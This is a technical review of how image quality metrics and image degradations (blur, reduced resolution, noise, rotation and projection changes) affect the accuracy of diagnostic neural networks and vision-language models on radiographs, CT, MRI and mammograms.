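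The two metrics use these numbers differently. As Kirchgasser, Kauba and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Image Quality Assessment for Hand- and Fingervein Biometrics*, explain, BRISQUE's developers trained it on photographs with added blur, noise and compression errors, together with people's ratings of them. NIQE uses no ratings. It measures the distance between an image's numbers and those of a set of good photographs, with the formula

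D = √[(ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂)],

where ν₁ and Σ₁ are the averages and covariances of the numbers for the photographs, and ν₂ and Σ₂ are those for the image. Lower scores are better for both metrics.

A radiograph or scan can differ greatly from a photograph without being a bad image. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2024) tested the main metrics on MRI scans of 100 brains with tumours, using 11 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. The table gives median scores over all strengths.

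| Metric | Better score | Undistorted | Blurred | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the Laplacian | Higher | 344,000 | 27,500 | 1,510,000 |
| BRISQUE | Lower | 62.9 | 73.7 | 43.7 |
| NIQE | Lower | 23.6 | 25.0 | 37.1 |
| SSIM | Higher | 1 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| PSNR (decibels) | Higher | Infinite | 38.3 | 31.5 |

Blur cut the variance of the Laplacian, a measure of sharpness, to about a twelfth, as it should. But noise more than quadrupled it, because random specks also produce abrupt changes in brightness. Noise also improved the BRISQUE score. Blur barely changed SSIM, but adding a constant to every pixel lowered it to 0.29, even though this leaves the anatomy intact. SSIM fell because much of each image was black background, and its brightness factor drops almost to zero when black turns grey. Dohmen and colleagues advise against using NIQE on medical images, partly because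 its scores varied with the way they rescaled brightness.

### Anatomy changes the score

These metrics also depend on the body part being imaged. A row of pixels across the five fingers of a hand crosses ten outer bone edges, while a row of the same length across an upper arm crosses two. If only these edges are counted and all are equally sharp, the hand's Laplacian variance is five times as high. Shoulder and finger images can therefore have very different scores even when they are equally good for diagnosis.

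Measures of noise have the same problem. *AnatomIQ* found that the natural texture of soft tissue adds to the measured noise, unlike the smooth material of a test object. The toolkit applies the same CNR limits to every body region, although its developers acknowledge that the contrast needed to detect an abnormality varies with region and clinical task.

Mattiussi (2026), in *RIQE*, provides the clearest evidence that a photograph-based metric can work in one body region and fail badly in another. He fitted a NIQE-style model to 119 photographs with NIQE's published settings and used it to compare full-dose CT slices with noisier versions that simulated a lower dose. The model correctly gave the noisier image a worse score in 98.3% of chest pairs, but gave it a better score in all 240 abdominal pairs. The chest test was easier because the simulated dose was 10% of normal, compared with 25%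 for the abdomen, but that does not explain a complete reversal.

The constant C is probably part of the reason. In photographs, the local standard deviation σ is typically 10 to 40 in areas with some structure, so adding C = 1 to it makes little difference. In Mattiussi's scans from one manufacturer, the median σ was 7.60 in the chest and only 1.85 in the abdomen. The normalized values are then 88% of their full size in the chest and 65% in the abdomen, so they still vary with the amount of noise. In one series of CT-fitted models, reducing C from 1 to 0.01 raised the share of abdominal pairs ranked correctly from 5% to 83%.

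Mattiussi's final model, RIQE, used the smaller constant and 3,792 CT slices instead of photographs. It ordered all the chest pairs and 95.8% of the abdominal pairs correctly. Kirchgasser and colleagues found something similar with images of finger and hand veins, which some security systems use to identify people. BRISQUE and NIQE worked poorly after training on photographs, but mostly worked after training on vein images.

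However, retraining does not make scores comparable between regions. After allowing for chance, Mattiussi found that image statistics differed 2.7 times as much between chest and abdomen as between full-dose and reduced-dose images on the same manufacturer's scanners. Part of the difference between regions comes from scanner settings, because the hospitals used thinner slices and sharper processing for the chest. The data are not enough to determine how much comes from the settings and how much from the anatomy.

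Researchers often compare image quality scores only within the same body region. *LMM-IQA* (2025), which uses AI models to rate low-dose CT images, labels each image with its body region for this purpose. Researchers can also express a score relative to the average for its region. For example, sharpness scores might average 1,000 for fingers, with a standard deviation of 200, and 300 for shoulders, with a standard deviation of 50. A finger image that scores 900 would then be slightly blurrier than usual, while a shoulder image that scores 400 would be much sharper than usual, despite its lower raw score.

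This adjustment helps to find poor images within a region, but it removes any real difference in quality between regions. If every shoulder image in a hospital were blurred, the average shoulder image would still score as normal for its region. Raw scores mix anatomy with quality, while adjusted scores cannot show whether shoulder images are worse than finger images. These problems carry over when either kind of score is used to predict a network's accuracy in a new region.

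### Do the scores match diagnostic usefulness?

A metric might still be useful within one region if its scores matched doctors' ratings. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) made 1,571 degraded versions of 323 frontal chest radiographs by altering settings such as contrast and sharpness. Five radiologists and radiographers rated how usable each version was for diagnosis. The researchers then compared the metrics' rankings of the images with the ranking by average rating. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

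| Metric | Needs the original? | Rank correlation with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| HaarPSI | Yes | 0.87 |
| SSIM | Yes | 0.78 |
| PSNR | Yes | 0.52 |
| NIQE | No | 0.41 |
| SNR | No | 0.21 |

HaarPSI, which compares how the two images respond to simple edge filters, matched the clinicians' judgement most closely. The paper's abstract groups SSIM with PSNR among metrics that often fail to match expert judgement, but SSIM did much better here. The clinicians did not fully agree with each other, and correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.34 to 0.74.

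NIQE and SNR may have done badly partly because patients' chests differ. They use only the degraded image, so they cannot cancel out the patient's anatomy the way a metric that also uses the original can. The study did not include BRISQUE or the variance of the Laplacian, and its artificial changes may not resemble the faults in everyday radiographs.

Metrics that compare an image with an original also agreed more closely with radiologists in *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024), a study of MRI scans with motion artefacts. The originals were separate scans of each person lying still, which hospitals seldom have. Agreement among the metrics themselves is weaker evidence that they measure diagnostic quality. In *CBCT-IQ* (2026), a study of cone-beam CT, all the metrics ranked the same scanner setting best and gave different scores to images that experts had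 rated equal. The researchers caution that this does not make the metrics better than the experts at judging diagnostic quality.

Expert ratings are also only a substitute for the diagnosis itself. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared metrics with the performance of a network that outlines brain tumours on MRI. They blurred only the edges of the tumours, at three increasing strengths. The estimated quality of the outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.948 to 0.932, 0.893 and 0.845, but nearly all the metrics that work without an original image to compare against stayed the same. The exact figures are uncertain because a second network estimated them.

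The study mostly used metrics that developers use to judge AI-generated images, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two collections of images. It did not include BRISQUE or NIQE, but the failure resembles the example of the erased fracture, because the edge of a tumour covers few pixels and changes to it barely affect a score for the whole image.

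Mattiussi found that even RIQE, a metric fitted to CT, can give a slice a better score after smoothing has removed most of a lesion's signal. He added artificial lesions 4 mm wide to noisy abdominal slices and then smoothed the slices. At one strength, a filter that flattens texture but keeps strong edges left 29% of the lesion's signal, yet the smoothed slice scored better than the unsmoothed one in all 18 cases. A plain blurring filter at the same strength left 70% of the signal, but the blurred slices never scored better than the unsmoothed ones.

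Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that such disagreements are a reason to judge images by how well they serve the task doctors need them for. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but the article gives their own views. In a task-based assessment, readers look for disease, and researchers compare their answers with a reference standard to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

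Their main example is a liver CT study that compared low-dose images reconstructed by AI software with ordinary images at the standard dose. Three readers gave the AI images an average quality score of 3.6 out of 5, against 3.4 for the ordinary ones. The SNR in the tumours was also higher on the AI images, at 4.2 against 3.5. But the readers found only 136 of the 161 tumours (84.5%) on the AI images, compared with 159 (98.8%) on the ordinary ones. The study changed the dose and the software together, so it does not show which change caused the readers to miss more tumours. It shows that an image can look better and have a higher SNR while being worse for finding cancer.

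Task-based tests take a lot of work because researchers have to establish the right answers and organize several readers. Delfino and colleagues add that the results may not carry over to another task. For example, if readers or a network can still find wrist fractures on low-dose radiographs, researchers would have to repeat the test on ribs to learn whether the images are good enough there.

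## What happens to a network's answers when images lose sharpness or resolution?

To test whether poorer images change a network's diagnosis, researchers take images that the network reads well, blur or shrink them by known amounts, and run the network again. The patients and the reference standard stay the same, so any drop in accuracy comes from the change to the images.

### How a fracture line disappears

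A digital chest radiograph typically measures about 2,000 × 2,500 pixels, according to the tuberculosis study *Assessing the Impact of Image Resolution on Deep Learning*. Many researchers shrink it to 224 × 224, which leaves about 1% of the pixels. *MetaChest* notes that images that small are adequate for telling cars from dogs, but the patterns that distinguish chest diseases are often extremely subtle.

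An image loses small details when each pixel covers too much of the body. At MURA's input width of 320 pixels, each pixel covers 0.94 mm of a shoulder in a field 300 mm wide, but 0.25 mm of a finger in a field 80 mm wide. A fracture line 0.5 mm wide then spans about half a pixel in the shoulder and two pixels in the finger.

Suppose also that the line is 60 units darker than the bone around it, and that the software averages neighbouring pixels when it shrinks the image. In the finger, two columns of pixels are darker by 60 units. In the shoulder, one column is darker by 32 units, or two columns by 16 units each if the line falls across a pixel boundary. The edge filter described earlier, with rows of −1, 0, 1, gives 3 × 60 = 180 at the edge of the finger fracture, and 96 or 48 in the shoulder.

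A network can lose weaker responses entirely, because each filter usually adds a learned constant to its sum before the network sets negative values to zero. If that constant is −60, the finger fracture still gives 120, but the shoulder fracture gives either 36 or nothing, depending on where the line falls on the pixel grid. For the shoulder fracture to span two full pixels, the input would have to be 1,200 pixels wide, with 14 times as many pixels in total.

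Blur has a similar effect without changing the number of pixels. Gaussian blur, the kind that most experiments use, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, and its standard deviation σ sets the strength of the blur. At the centre of a straight line *w* pixels wide, the share of the contrast that remains is

erf(*w* / (2√2 σ)),

which is the probability that a normally distributed value falls within *w*/2 of its mean. A line two pixels wide keeps 68% of its contrast at σ = 1, 38% at σ = 2 and 26% at σ = 3. A shadow 20 pixels wide keeps more than 99% even at σ = 3. Blur therefore removes hairline fractures long before it removes an enlarged heart. Networks trained on photographs also depend heavily on texture, which makes them particularly sensitive to blur, a result of Geirhos and colleagues that *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language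 Models* (2026) cites.

Resolution alone cannot explain the gaps between regions. By the arithmetic above, fingers should be the easiest region of the arm for a network with a fixed input size, and shoulders one of the hardest, but the MURA network did much worse on fingers than on shoulders. Resolution could still contribute if finger fractures are much finer than shoulder fractures, but they would have to be almost four times as fine just to cancel the finger's advantage in resolution.

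### Degrading images of one small bone

The most detailed test on bone radiographs, *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* (Lin, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), used a CNN that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone on the thumb side of the wrist. A program first finds and crops the scaphoid on each radiograph, and the CNN receives the crop at 240 × 240 pixels. The researchers tuned the CNN on 5,286 radiographs from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan and tested it on 640 others, 46% of which showed a fracture.

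They then made more than 40 altered versions of the test set. The table gives the CNN's accuracy at each level of alteration, from mildest to most severe, and the last column gives its sensitivity and specificity at the most severe level. The specificities are derived from other numbers in the paper.

| Change | Levels | Accuracy at each level (%) | Sensitivity / specificity at the last level |
|---|---|---|---|
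| None | – | 92.0 | 91% / 93% |
| Gaussian blur (σ in pixels) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 90.3, 84.2, 80.8, 76.3, 72.5, 72.0 | 84% / 62% |
| Whole radiograph shrunk to a set width (pixels) | 1,400, 1,200, 1,000, 800, 600, 400 | 89.4, 88.0, 86.7, 85.2, 81.7, 71.9 | 92% / 55% |
| Grey noise (standard deviation) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 91.1, 89.1, 86.9, 84.2, 81.7, 77.3 | 88% / 68% |
| Coloured noise (standard deviation) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 91.6, 90.9, 89.7, 88.9, 85.5, 82.2 | 87% / 78% |
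| JPEG compression (strength) | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 91.4, 89.2, 86.9, 86.1, 76.6 | 91% / 64% |
| Local contrast enhancement (limit) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 88.8, 82.5, 79.5, 78.1, 77.0 | 54% / 97% |

With 640 images, the margin of error on each accuracy is two to three and a half percentage points, so the mildest changes made little or no difference. Blur and shrinking reduced accuracy the most, both to about 72%. Lin and colleagues call resolution the dominant factor in their abstract, but in their discussion they count resizing among the milder changes. Their data cannot show whether blur or shrinking is worse, because there is no obvious way to compare a blur of σ = 3 with a width of 400 pixels. The figures above come from their results table, but their text gives higher accuracies under JPEG compression.

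Most of the extra errors were false alarms. At σ = 1.5, the CNN found slightly more fractures than on the sharp images (92.5% against 91.2%), but its specificity had fallen from 93% to 71%. A new threshold would probably correct little of the loss at σ = 3, even though the pattern looks like a score shift. By a rough estimate from the bell-curve model used in the earlier wrist and rib example, the best threshold would raise accuracy at σ = 3 only from 72% to about 74%. Under the same model, the AUROC falls from 0.98 on the clean images to 0.82 at σ = 3, which suggests that the CNN lost accuracy mostly because it became worse at telling broken scaphoids from intact ones.

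Local contrast enhancement is a standard technique for making X-ray images easier for people to read, but at the strongest setting the CNN missed nearly half of the fractures. Results from the same model suggest that a new threshold would bring accuracy back up from 77% to about 84%. Lin and colleagues think the enhancement obscures the contrast along the fracture line, and they advise against using it unless the network has been trained on enhanced images.

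Lin and colleagues also tested whether PSNR and SSIM, which compare an altered image with the original, could predict the CNN's accuracy. They pooled 18,560 altered images, leaving out the contrast-enhanced ones, sorted them by SSIM into 25 groups, and plotted each group's accuracy against its average PSNR and SSIM. Accuracy had a strong linear relationship with both (*p* < 0.001), and the researchers conclude that both metrics reliably predict performance.

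That conclusion holds on average across many kinds of damage, but not for individual kinds. Images blurred at σ = 3 and images shrunk to a width of 1,400 pixels had almost the same average PSNR (34.8 and 34.5 decibels) and SSIM (0.87 and 0.88), but the CNN's accuracy was 72.0% on the blurred images and 89.4% on the shrunken ones. The researchers averaged out this difference by mixing all the kinds of damage in each group. In a separate analysis, they found that accuracy was 5% to 12% lower for blur than for other changes with similar PSNR.

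The study also tested screenshots, which doctors commonly send to colleagues in an emergency instead of the original file. On screenshots of the whole wrist, the CNN's accuracy was 86.3% at 900 × 1,050 pixels, 82.8% at 550 × 780, and 78.1% for a third set, 600 pixels wide, from a different viewing program. Lin and colleagues recommend zooming in on the scaphoid before taking the screenshot, so that the bone covers more pixels. Misplacing the crop around the scaphoid had less effect, lowering accuracy by at most six percentage points.

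The tests covered one CNN and one bone. The CNN had learned only from sharp images, so the results combine two effects of blur, which removes information and also makes images unlike those in the training set. A network trained on blurred images would do well on them if unfamiliarity is the main problem, but training cannot restore lost information.

### Training at every size

Researchers can measure the effect of lost information on its own by training a separate copy of the network at each input size. Each copy is then tested at the resolution it was trained on, so any remaining drop in accuracy comes from the missing detail.

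In 2020, Carl Sabottke and Bradley Spieler trained CNNs at nine image sizes on a collection of more than 112,000 chest radiographs, as HealthExec's *Does size matter?* describes. The sizes ran from 32 × 32 to 600 × 600 pixels, and AUROCs were highest between 256 and 448. The benefit of a larger image depended on the diagnosis. Sabottke and Spieler suggested that these differences could indicate how difficult each finding is to detect, as quoted in Health Imaging's *Experts urge radiology to be more cognizant of image resolution’s impact*. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) found an average AUROC of 0.842 at 1,024 pixels, compared with 0.827 at 256. Its results suggested that 256 pixels are too few for small nodules.

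A much larger comparison links the benefit of higher resolution to the size of the abnormality. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, used 816,183 chest radiographs from seven collections and trained a modern CNN and a vision transformer at 224 and 512 pixels. For the six collections of mostly adult patients, the median gain in AUROC at the higher resolution was about 0.01. AUROC rose most for small, localized abnormalities and those that doctors recognize by their boundaries, and hardly changed for findings in large structures.

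Larger images did not consistently help in the seventh collection, which consisted of children's radiographs. One possible reason is that a small child's chest is narrower than an adult's, so each pixel covers less of it even at 224 pixels. Other possible reasons are that this collection was the smallest and that its three labels (pneumonia, inflamed airways and no finding) did not include nodules or other small targets.

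The CNN gained more from the larger, 512-pixel images than the transformer did when both started from weights trained on ordinary photographs. The CNN's AUROC rose in all six adult collections, by 0.006 to 0.021, while the transformer's change ranged from a loss of 0.019 to a gain of 0.015. The difference largely disappeared when both started from DINOv3, weights that Meta had adapted to high-resolution images, and the transformer then gained 0.001 to 0.019. Much of the transformer's weakness at 512 pixels therefore seems to come from its earlier training.

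When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues repeated the test with larger images, at 1,024 pixels, they found a significant gain in only two of 15 comparisons across three collections, both with the CNN. One transformer's AUROC fell by 0.079 on the children's radiographs, and another's fell by 0.066 on a collection of adult radiographs. This type of transformer divides the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so it relates 196 patches to one another at 224 pixels and 4,096 at 1,024. Each patch of the larger image shows a much smaller piece of the chest, and weights learned at lower resolutions may not suit such pieces.

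The same levelling-off appears in other kinds of images. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, tested five CNNs and five transformers on 12 collections, including skin photographs, retinal scans, breast ultrasound and abdominal CT. Median accuracy was 72.4% at 28 pixels, 77.0% at 64, 79.4% at 128 and 80.1% at 224. Among the fully trained networks, a DenseNet-121, the same type of CNN as in MURA, scored 87.1% at both 128 and 224 pixels, while a standard transformer rose from 84.9% to 86.1%. The researchers recommend smaller images for early development work because they take less computation to process. It isn't safe to apply that advice to fracture detection, because a task that depends on fine detail could lose accuracy even if the average over 12 collections barely changes.

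### Small targets on mammograms

Mammograms are a good test of the role of fine detail because breast masses vary greatly in size. In *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026) trained 18 detectors at six input sizes, from 512 × 416 to 1,600 × 1,280 pixels, and tested them on 219 mammograms with 237 masses. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarizes how many masses a detector finds and how many false marks it makes. A mark counted as correct if its overlap with the radiologists' box was at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes.

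The median score for all masses rose from 0.626 with the smallest input to 0.660 with the largest. The researchers also split the masses by size into three groups of roughly equal number. The score for the smallest masses rose the most, from 0.367 to 0.441, while the middle group gained 0.007 and the largest 0.032. The time needed to read a mammogram rose from 24 to 114 milliseconds, which would hardly matter in a clinic.

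Small masses remained the hardest to detect at every input size, and a shortage of pixels cannot be the whole reason. A mass that covers 0.25% of the mammogram, which is in the smallest third, occupies about 5,100 pixels at the highest resolution. That is more than twice the roughly 2,100 pixels that a mass covering 1% occupies at the lowest resolution. Yet the score for small masses at the highest resolution, 0.441, was far below the score for all masses at the lowest. Small masses may also have less contrast or look more like normal tissue.

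The size of the gains is uncertain. Buyukdemirci and Saritas excluded 51 of the 108 combinations of detector and input size because they scored below 0.60 on the test images. Nine or ten detectors remained at each size, not necessarily the same ones, so the medians could differ partly because they come from different detectors. Each group also had only about 80 masses, and each detector used a single random starting point.

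### Lost detail or unfamiliar images?

An older study separated the two effects of blur, and it tested radiologists alongside networks. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred 720 mammogram examinations at nine levels, including no blur. They measured the blur in millimetres on the breast and not in pixels, so that a given level removed the same anatomical detail from every image. Their filter multiplies each spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles per millimetre, by

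exp(−D² / 2D₀²),

where D is the frequency and D₀ sets the strength. Coarse patterns have low frequencies and pass almost unchanged, while a pattern at frequency D₀ keeps 61% of its contrast.

Ten radiologists read each examination once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, because seeing it again at another level would have influenced their answers. Five copies of a network read every examination at every level. To compare the incomplete set of human readings with the complete set from the networks, Makino and colleagues modelled the probability that a reader would call a breast malignant as

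σ(*b* + μ + γ + ν).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and the four terms stand for the type of lesion, the individual case, the level of blur and the individual reader. The researchers estimated γ, which isolates the effect of blur, separately for each type of lesion. They also used the model to calculate how well each group separated malignant from other breasts, measured by the largest gap between sensitivity and false positive rate at any threshold.

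The effect of blur depended on the type of lesion. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium, so blur should make them hard to see, and both radiologists and networks did worse on them. Radiologists got steadily worse under mild blur and then levelled off, while the networks held steady under mild blur and got progressively worse under severe blur. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger. Blur had almost no effect on radiologists' ability to recognize them but clearly reduced the networks'.

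Makino and colleagues then trained new networks on blurred images. The new networks still did worse on microcalcifications under severe blur, which means the blur had removed information they needed. For soft tissue lesions, they separated malignant from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. Enough information had survived in those cases, but the original networks had learned to use finer detail that the blur removed.

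In a further test, seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious areas on each image in 120 of the examinations. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked areas harmed the original networks about as much as blurring the whole image, so the fine detail they used lay mostly outside those areas. Makino and colleagues call this detail "spurious" because radiologists manage without it. That goes slightly too far. The experiment shows that a network can do without the detail, but faint signs elsewhere in the breast might still carry real information, as the researchers acknowledge in the case of microcalcifications.

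Analysing all the lesions together would have made radiologists and networks appear about equally sensitive to blur. Comparisons between body regions could have the same problem, since an average over hairline fractures, dislocations and metal plates could hide a similar contrast. But the test set contained only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain. The networks also date from 2020, and newer ones may use different features.

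### The same blur in different subgroups

Average accuracy under blur can also hide differences between patient groups. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) trained two CNNs and two transformers on each of two kinds of image, chest radiographs and photographs of skin lesions. They changed the blur, sharpness, brightness, contrast and gamma (the balance between dark and light tones) of the test images, then analysed the results separately by race and sex for the radiographs and by age and sex for the photographs.

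In most cases, altering the images barely changed AUROC but did change sensitivity and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, often together. This is the same score shift as in the wrist and rib example. In the scaphoid result, by contrast, blur also made the network worse at ranking the images. The difference may come from the targets. In the chest radiographs, the researchers concentrated on pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and on the absence of any finding. Fluid often fills a large area that stays visible after moderate blur, while a scaphoid fracture can be a thin line.

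The transformers' error rates were steadier than the CNNs'. The advantage shrank substantially when Islam and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch, without first training it on ordinary photographs, so here too earlier training mattered as well as design. Error rates also changed more for some patient groups, such as Black patients, who made up 7% of the main chest collection.

Neither Islam and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues compared body regions. Such a comparison would require researchers to blur or otherwise degrade images of several regions by the same amount, measure the loss in each, and decide whether to define "the same amount" in pixels or millimetres. With the fields of view and 320-pixel input from the earlier example, a one-pixel blur covers 0.94 mm of a shoulder but 0.25 mm of a finger. Equal blur in pixels would do more damage to anatomical detail in the shoulder,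 while equal blur in millimetres would spread over more pixels in the finger. Millimetres, which Makino and colleagues used, are better for testing how well a network reads anatomy, but pixels better represent what happens when software processes every image in the same way.

### Vision-language models

The networks discussed so far give scores for a fixed list of conditions. Vision-language models, such as those behind general chatbots, take an image and a written question and reply in text. They learn from far more varied images, so they might be less sensitive to poor image quality.

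Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested models on brain MRI, chest radiographs and OCT scans, which use light to show the layers of the retina at the back of the eye. They took 200 images of each kind, half from patients with disease, and added noise, simulated movement, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. Each artefact had a weak version that left the image readable and a strong version that made it impossible to grade. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two medical models, BiomedCLIP and MedGemma.

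The models did poorly even on the original images, with average accuracies of about 60% to 65% where guessing would give 50%. Weak artefacts lowered accuracy by 3% of its original value on MRI, 9% on OCT and 10% on chest radiographs. Some individual drops were much larger, such as BiomedCLIP's fall from 76% to 47% on chest radiographs after the researchers added weak noise. But light cropping raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on brain MRI by 13%, which suggests that its original answers were not very stable.

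A useful system should at least recognize an image it cannot read, but on average the models flagged only 19% of the ungradable MRI scans, 13% of the OCT scans and 12% of the chest radiographs. Flagging also depended heavily on how the request was worded. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of MRI scans with strong noise when it could answer freely, but only 5% when it had to use a fixed format.

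OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the general models in that test, and newer evidence covers only some of their successors. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of MedGemma, on questions about medical images. Motion blur and Gaussian blur caused the largest drops, around eight percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, and also the largest drop, 36.1 points. The other models lost less than eight points. A model that relies less on the image also has less accuracy to lose when the image gets worse, so these smaller losses are not necessarily a sign of better vision.

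The medical models were not stable on every task. MedGemma, tuned to mark the location of a structure or abnormality on an image, scored 65.4% on clean images but 22.3% on degraded ones. Noise and compression lowered this score the most. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), a related study of chest radiographs, tested models that match each image to its written report. Noise was again the most harmful change, and even mild levels substantially reduced performance in all the models.

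## What do distortion, rotation and overlapping anatomy do to accuracy?

A sharp image can still show the anatomy at a misleading angle, upside down or behind another structure. Dental X-rays are useful for studying how this affects accuracy because the upper and lower teeth are similar targets in the same patient, but the beam reaches them at different angles and through different surroundings.

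### Shifted and rotated images

A CNN applies the same filters across the whole image, so if a fracture line moves, the responses to it move too. Many networks then average each feature map before the final layer, which makes the position of a response irrelevant.

This tolerance is incomplete, because networks shrink their feature maps between layers. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, describe a filter that responds only when a pattern lies at its centre. If the network then keeps only every second value, the response is lost when the pattern falls on an odd pixel. When they shifted photographs by one pixel, the top answers of three common CNNs changed for 5% to 14% of photographs cropped in the usual way, and for 11% to 29% of small photographs pasted onto a black background.

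Newer networks are still sensitive to small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading general-purpose vision models. Their remedy reduced the share of images that a model could misclassify because of such a shift to less than 5%, but lowered accuracy by 1%. Shifts can have a modest effect on medical images. In the scaphoid study, *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, misplaced crops did modest harm, probably mainly by cutting off parts of the bone.

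Rotating an image changes how the filters respond to it. The edge filter described earlier gave 450 at a sharp vertical edge. After a 90-degree turn the edge is horizontal, each row of the filter covers even brightness, and the result is zero. After a 180-degree turn the result is −450, which the network sets to zero. Other filters respond to the rotated edge, but the weights in later layers were fitted to the combinations of responses that upright images produced during training.

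Stretching affects the first layer less because edges remain edges, but it changes the distances between them. If a tooth 100 pixels long appears 20% longer, its root tip moves 20 pixels relative to its crown, far more than pooling in the early layers can compensate for.

In *SRE-Conv*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a common CNN, ResNet-18, on ten collections of medical images without rotated copies, then tested it on images rotated in steps of 10 degrees. Accuracy at recognizing pneumonia fell from 93.3% to 77.4%. Accuracy fell by 47 percentage points on images of abdominal organs, which always show the body in the same orientation, but by only 3 points on blood cells, which have no natural orientation.

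They also built a CNN whose filter weights depend only on the distance from the filter's centre, so turning the image barely changes the responses. It scored 90.6% on the original pneumonia images and 90.2% on the rotated ones. The network does worse when orientation carries information. On three-dimensional organ scans in their usual position, it scored 74.8%, against 95.7% for an ordinary network.

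### Hands turned upside down

Rotating a hand radiograph can cause large errors in software that estimates a child's bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity. Doctors compare this estimate with the child's real age to detect growth disorders. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) describes a test in which a University of Maryland team altered hand radiographs from two collections, of 1,425 and 1,202 images, and ran them through the program that had won a 2017 bone-age competition. The program's mean error was 6.9 months on the original images and 45.2 months after a 180-degree rotation. Its average estimate fell from 135.2 months (about 11 years) to 97.8 months (about eight years).

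Samantha Santomartino, who presented the work, acknowledged that some of the alterations were extreme, but said that rotated images were not uncommon in practice and that milder changes also increased the error. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) caution in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* that the results apply to that program and that other designs may behave differently.

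Rotating an image by 180 degrees removes no information, so software can undo the rotation if it detects it. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes a network that distinguished upright, inverted and sideways chest radiographs with an AUROC of 1.00.

Developers can also train the diagnostic network on altered images. In *Iterations on a Classic*, Horst, Erickson and Faghani (2024) trained a network on 12,611 hand radiographs with random flips, rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Its mean error was 5.6 months on 1,425 images altered in the same ways. This result is weak evidence of how the network would handle other alterations, but it suggests that developers could have prevented much of the 45-month error by training this way.

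### When the projection changes

A change in the angle between beam, body and detector is harder to correct, because it changes which parts of the body overlap in each pixel. It can also shorten a structure's shadow, which radiographers call foreshortening. If the rays arrive at right angles to the detector, a straight bone or tooth root of length L tilted at an angle θ to the detector casts a shadow about L cos θ long. A 14 mm root tilted by 30 degrees casts a shadow of about 12.1 mm.

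Whether foreshortening leads to a wrong diagnosis depends on which measurement the diagnosis uses. Dentists grade bone loss from gum disease as a share of the root's length. Hoss, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Periodontal Bone Loss on Periapical Radiographs*, classed up to 15% as mild, 15% to 33% as moderate and more than 33% as severe. A patient who has lost 4.4 mm of bone along a 14 mm root has lost 31%, which is moderate. If the whole root appears 13% shorter on the radiograph, the lost part shrinks in proportion, so the share and the grade stay the same.

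Uneven distortion does change the measured share of bone loss. If the upper part of the root, where bone has been lost, is magnified 1.2 times as much as the rest, it measures 4.4 × 1.2 = 5.28 mm. The remaining 9.6 mm is unchanged, so the measured loss is 5.28 / 14.88 = 35%. A moderate case is then classified as severe, although the patient's bone is the same. Here, a difference in magnification of about 7.5% would be enough to cross the boundary between moderate and severe.

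Differences in distance alone rarely produce that much. With the tube 300 mm from the detector, magnification differs by only about 3% between two points whose distances from the detector differ by 10 mm. A bent film or plate can stretch one part of a tooth more than the rest. *Influence of the Tube Angle on the Measurement Accuracy*, a bench experiment on implants in cattle ribs, gives a more realistic scale for errors of angle. Researchers tilted the X-ray beam by up to 15 degrees, and vertical tilt distorted the bone measurements by tenths of a millimetre. An error of 0.3 mm would turn the 4.4 mm loss into 4.7 mm, or 33.6%, which also crosses the boundary. The same error would not cross it for a patient who had lost 20% of the bone.

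A network can remain accurate despite a real change in projection. Pape, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Applicability and robustness of an artificial intelligence-based assessment*, ran commercial bone-age software on a straight and an oblique view of the same hand from each of 1,253 children. The mean error against the child's actual age was 11.1 months on the straight views and 11.0 on the oblique.

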